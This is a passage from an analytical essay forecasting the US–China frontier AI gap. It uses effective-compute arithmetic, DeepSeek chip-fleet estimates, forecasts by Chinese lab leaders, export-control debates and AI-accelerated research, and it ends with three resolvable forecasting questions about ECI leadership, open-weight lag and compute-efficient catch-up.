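Epoch AI wrote in April 2026 that the gap was unlikely to narrow much for two to three years, because of export controls and the difficulty of expanding chip production. After that, it said, the outcome would depend on export controls, smuggling, renting compute and how hard China's government pushes for AGI. Events since then have supported the forecast, but it is easy to satisfy because either a constant gap or a much wider one would fit it.

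Liang's aim of cutting DeepSeek's lag to three to six months is more demanding. With the leaders' effective compute growing 15x a year, CAISI's measured lag of eight months corresponds to an effective gap of 6.1x, a six-month lag to 3.9x and a three-month lag to 2.0x. If American fleets grow fourfold in a year and relative efficiency doesn't change, DeepSeek's fleet would have to grow to

20,000 × 4 × (6.1 ÷ 3.9) ≈ 125,000 H100s

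to reach six months, and to about 245,000 to reach three. At $40,000 per installed chip, the $7.4 billion DeepSeek raised would buy 185,000, if DeepSeek spent everything on chips and someone would sell them. Six months is therefore conceivable, but three would probably take a better method. DeepSeek's release of V4.1-Flash after the meeting made its models cheaper to run without bringing them much closer to the leaders.

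At the Beijing conference in January 2026, Lin put the chance that a Chinese company would lead the world within three to five years at 20% or less. He based this estimate on the American labs' advantage in research compute. Spread evenly, it is about 4% to 7% a year. The forecast can't fail before 2029, but Kimi K3 is a useful early test, since it led one programming benchmark and was still months behind on broader measures.

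Tang Jie said early in 2026 that the gap might be widening. ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi* likewise describes the United States as pulling further ahead in the months before K3, although Epoch's averages for open-weight models hardly changed. In June, however, Tang told Elon Musk on X that China would match Anthropic's Mythos before the end of the year, according to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. A Chinese lab would have to do this less than nine months after Mythos Preview's April launch. That is possible, but Tang's own company has postponed the model most likely to prove him right.

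Some analysts reject the premise that limits on compute preserve a lead. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* argues that the gap shrank from 12–14 months to about two or three months while the United States was tightening its controls. Most careful measurements find a longer gap than that, and many restricted chips reached Chinese labs through rentals and smuggling, so the period was not a clean test of controls. Still, the lag clearly didn't grow in proportion to the restrictions. According to Rhodium Group, Jensen Huang's camp also argues that tighter controls speed up China's own chip industry. Chan, who partly agrees, expects the gap to widen in the near term and Chinese AI to become less vulnerable to American policy later.

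Anthropic also describes two outcomes for 2028, a commanding American lead if policymakers tighten controls and a close race if they don't. It has a commercial interest in the first outcome. The calculations above suggest that policy could change the lag in 2027 by about two months. That is a smaller difference than Anthropic's two outcomes imply, unless a few months become decisive.

### When AI speeds up AI research

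A lead of a few months could become decisive if leading models help build their successors. The lab with the best model would then improve its methods faster, and the lab with the most chips could run more copies of its own model. The gap could grow even if the ratio of chips stayed the same.

Suppose a leader has five times a follower's effective compute, and that both increase their physical compute 5x and their efficiency 3x a year. The lag is about seven months. Now suppose AI doubles the speed of the leader's research, so that its efficiency rises 3 × 3 = 9x in a year, while the follower gains nothing. After that year, the effective gap is 15x. The leader's effective compute has been growing 5 × 9 = 45x a year, so the follower has reached the level the leader was at

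12 × ln 15 ÷ ln 45 ≈ 8.5 months

earlier. The usual measure of lag has risen by only a month and a half, although the effective gap has tripled. At its old pace, the follower would need a full year to reach the leader's present level.

In practice the follower would gain something, because it can use its own models or copy the leader's discoveries. The need for compute to run experiments would also limit the leader. With the exponent of 0.47 from the AI Futures Project's figures, doubling research labour would make research only 1.4 times as fast.

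According to Rhodium Group, the main disagreement is whether the first lab to fully automate research would gain a decisive lead or the advance would spread gradually, as earlier ones did. Rhodium says full automation is not yet possible. In April, Epoch AI said the gains so far were perhaps noticeable but not game-changing, and expected that to change within a few years. Anthropic reported in September that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. But Anthropic's own models made those ratings, and the share of work Claude led doesn't measure how much faster the research went.

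The capability data do not yet show a clear effect. An effect should be easiest to see in the gap in ECI points, since the lag in months reacts so weakly. For open-weight models, the gap in points hardly changed between October 2025 and May 2026.

### Three questions that can be settled

**Will a Chinese model have the highest ECI score on 31 December 2027?** The answer should come from Epoch's published index as it stands on that day, because Epoch sometimes revises scores when it adds benchmarks. Only the central estimate of each score counts. A model is Chinese if its developer is headquartered in China, whether or not the developer publishes the weights.

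No Chinese model led at the end of 2023, 2024 or 2025, and the smallest gap Epoch found in those years was four months. Three years are too few for a precise base rate. Lin's forecast implies a 4% to 7% chance per year that a Chinese model takes the lead, and the new rule lowers the odds, so 4% is a reasonable estimate.

The forecast depends a lot on which index the question uses. State of AI's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* proposes a similar question about first place on Arena or on Artificial Analysis's index. It found that no Chinese model had taken and held first place on Arena's overall list. K3 came much closer to the leaders on Artificial Analysis's index than on the ECI, so a question that accepted first place on either Arena or Artificial Analysis's index would deserve a higher probability.

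**Will the open-weight lag on the ECI exceed nine months on 30 June 2027?** The analyst takes the best open-weight model available on that day, finds the first closed model that scored at least as high, and counts the months from that closed model's release to 30 June. This gives a longer lag than Epoch's usual averages because it includes the time since the open-weight model came out. At the start of December 2025, this method would have given a lag of more than seven months for the best Chinese models, while Epoch had reported three months for open-weight models in October.

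The result depends heavily on release dates. If GLM-5.5 came out in March 2027 seven months behind the leaders, the lag on 30 June would be at least ten months. If K4 came out in mid-June, also seven months behind, the lag would be about seven and a half months. An American open-weight model could also shorten the lag, because the question isn't limited to Chinese developers. The December 2025 figure suggests a base rate somewhat below one half for a lag of more than nine months, but the reported delays raise the probability to perhaps 55%.

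**By 31 December 2027, will a model match a frontier result within nine months, using a tenth of the training compute?** The frontier model must have had the highest ECI score when it was released, and the later model must score at least as high. Epoch's estimates of training compute, including post-training, determine the ratio. If Epoch publishes no estimate for one of the models, that pair doesn't count, because forecasters couldn't resolve a dispute over undisclosed figures. A distilled model should count if the question says so, but its total will then exclude its teacher's compute.

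R1 beat Grok 3 with far less compute, but Grok 3 never led the index, so that pair would fail the first condition. R1 and o1 would fail the second, because R1 only came close to o1's level. So no past case clearly meets both conditions. At the general rate of progress of 3x a year, cutting the compute required tenfold would take 25 months. At the catch-up rates of 16x to 60x a year, it would take seven to ten months. Those catch-up rates make a match within nine months roughly 50% likely, but American labs' secrecy makes it less likely that anyone could demonstrate one, so the probability of a recorded yes is closer to 25%.
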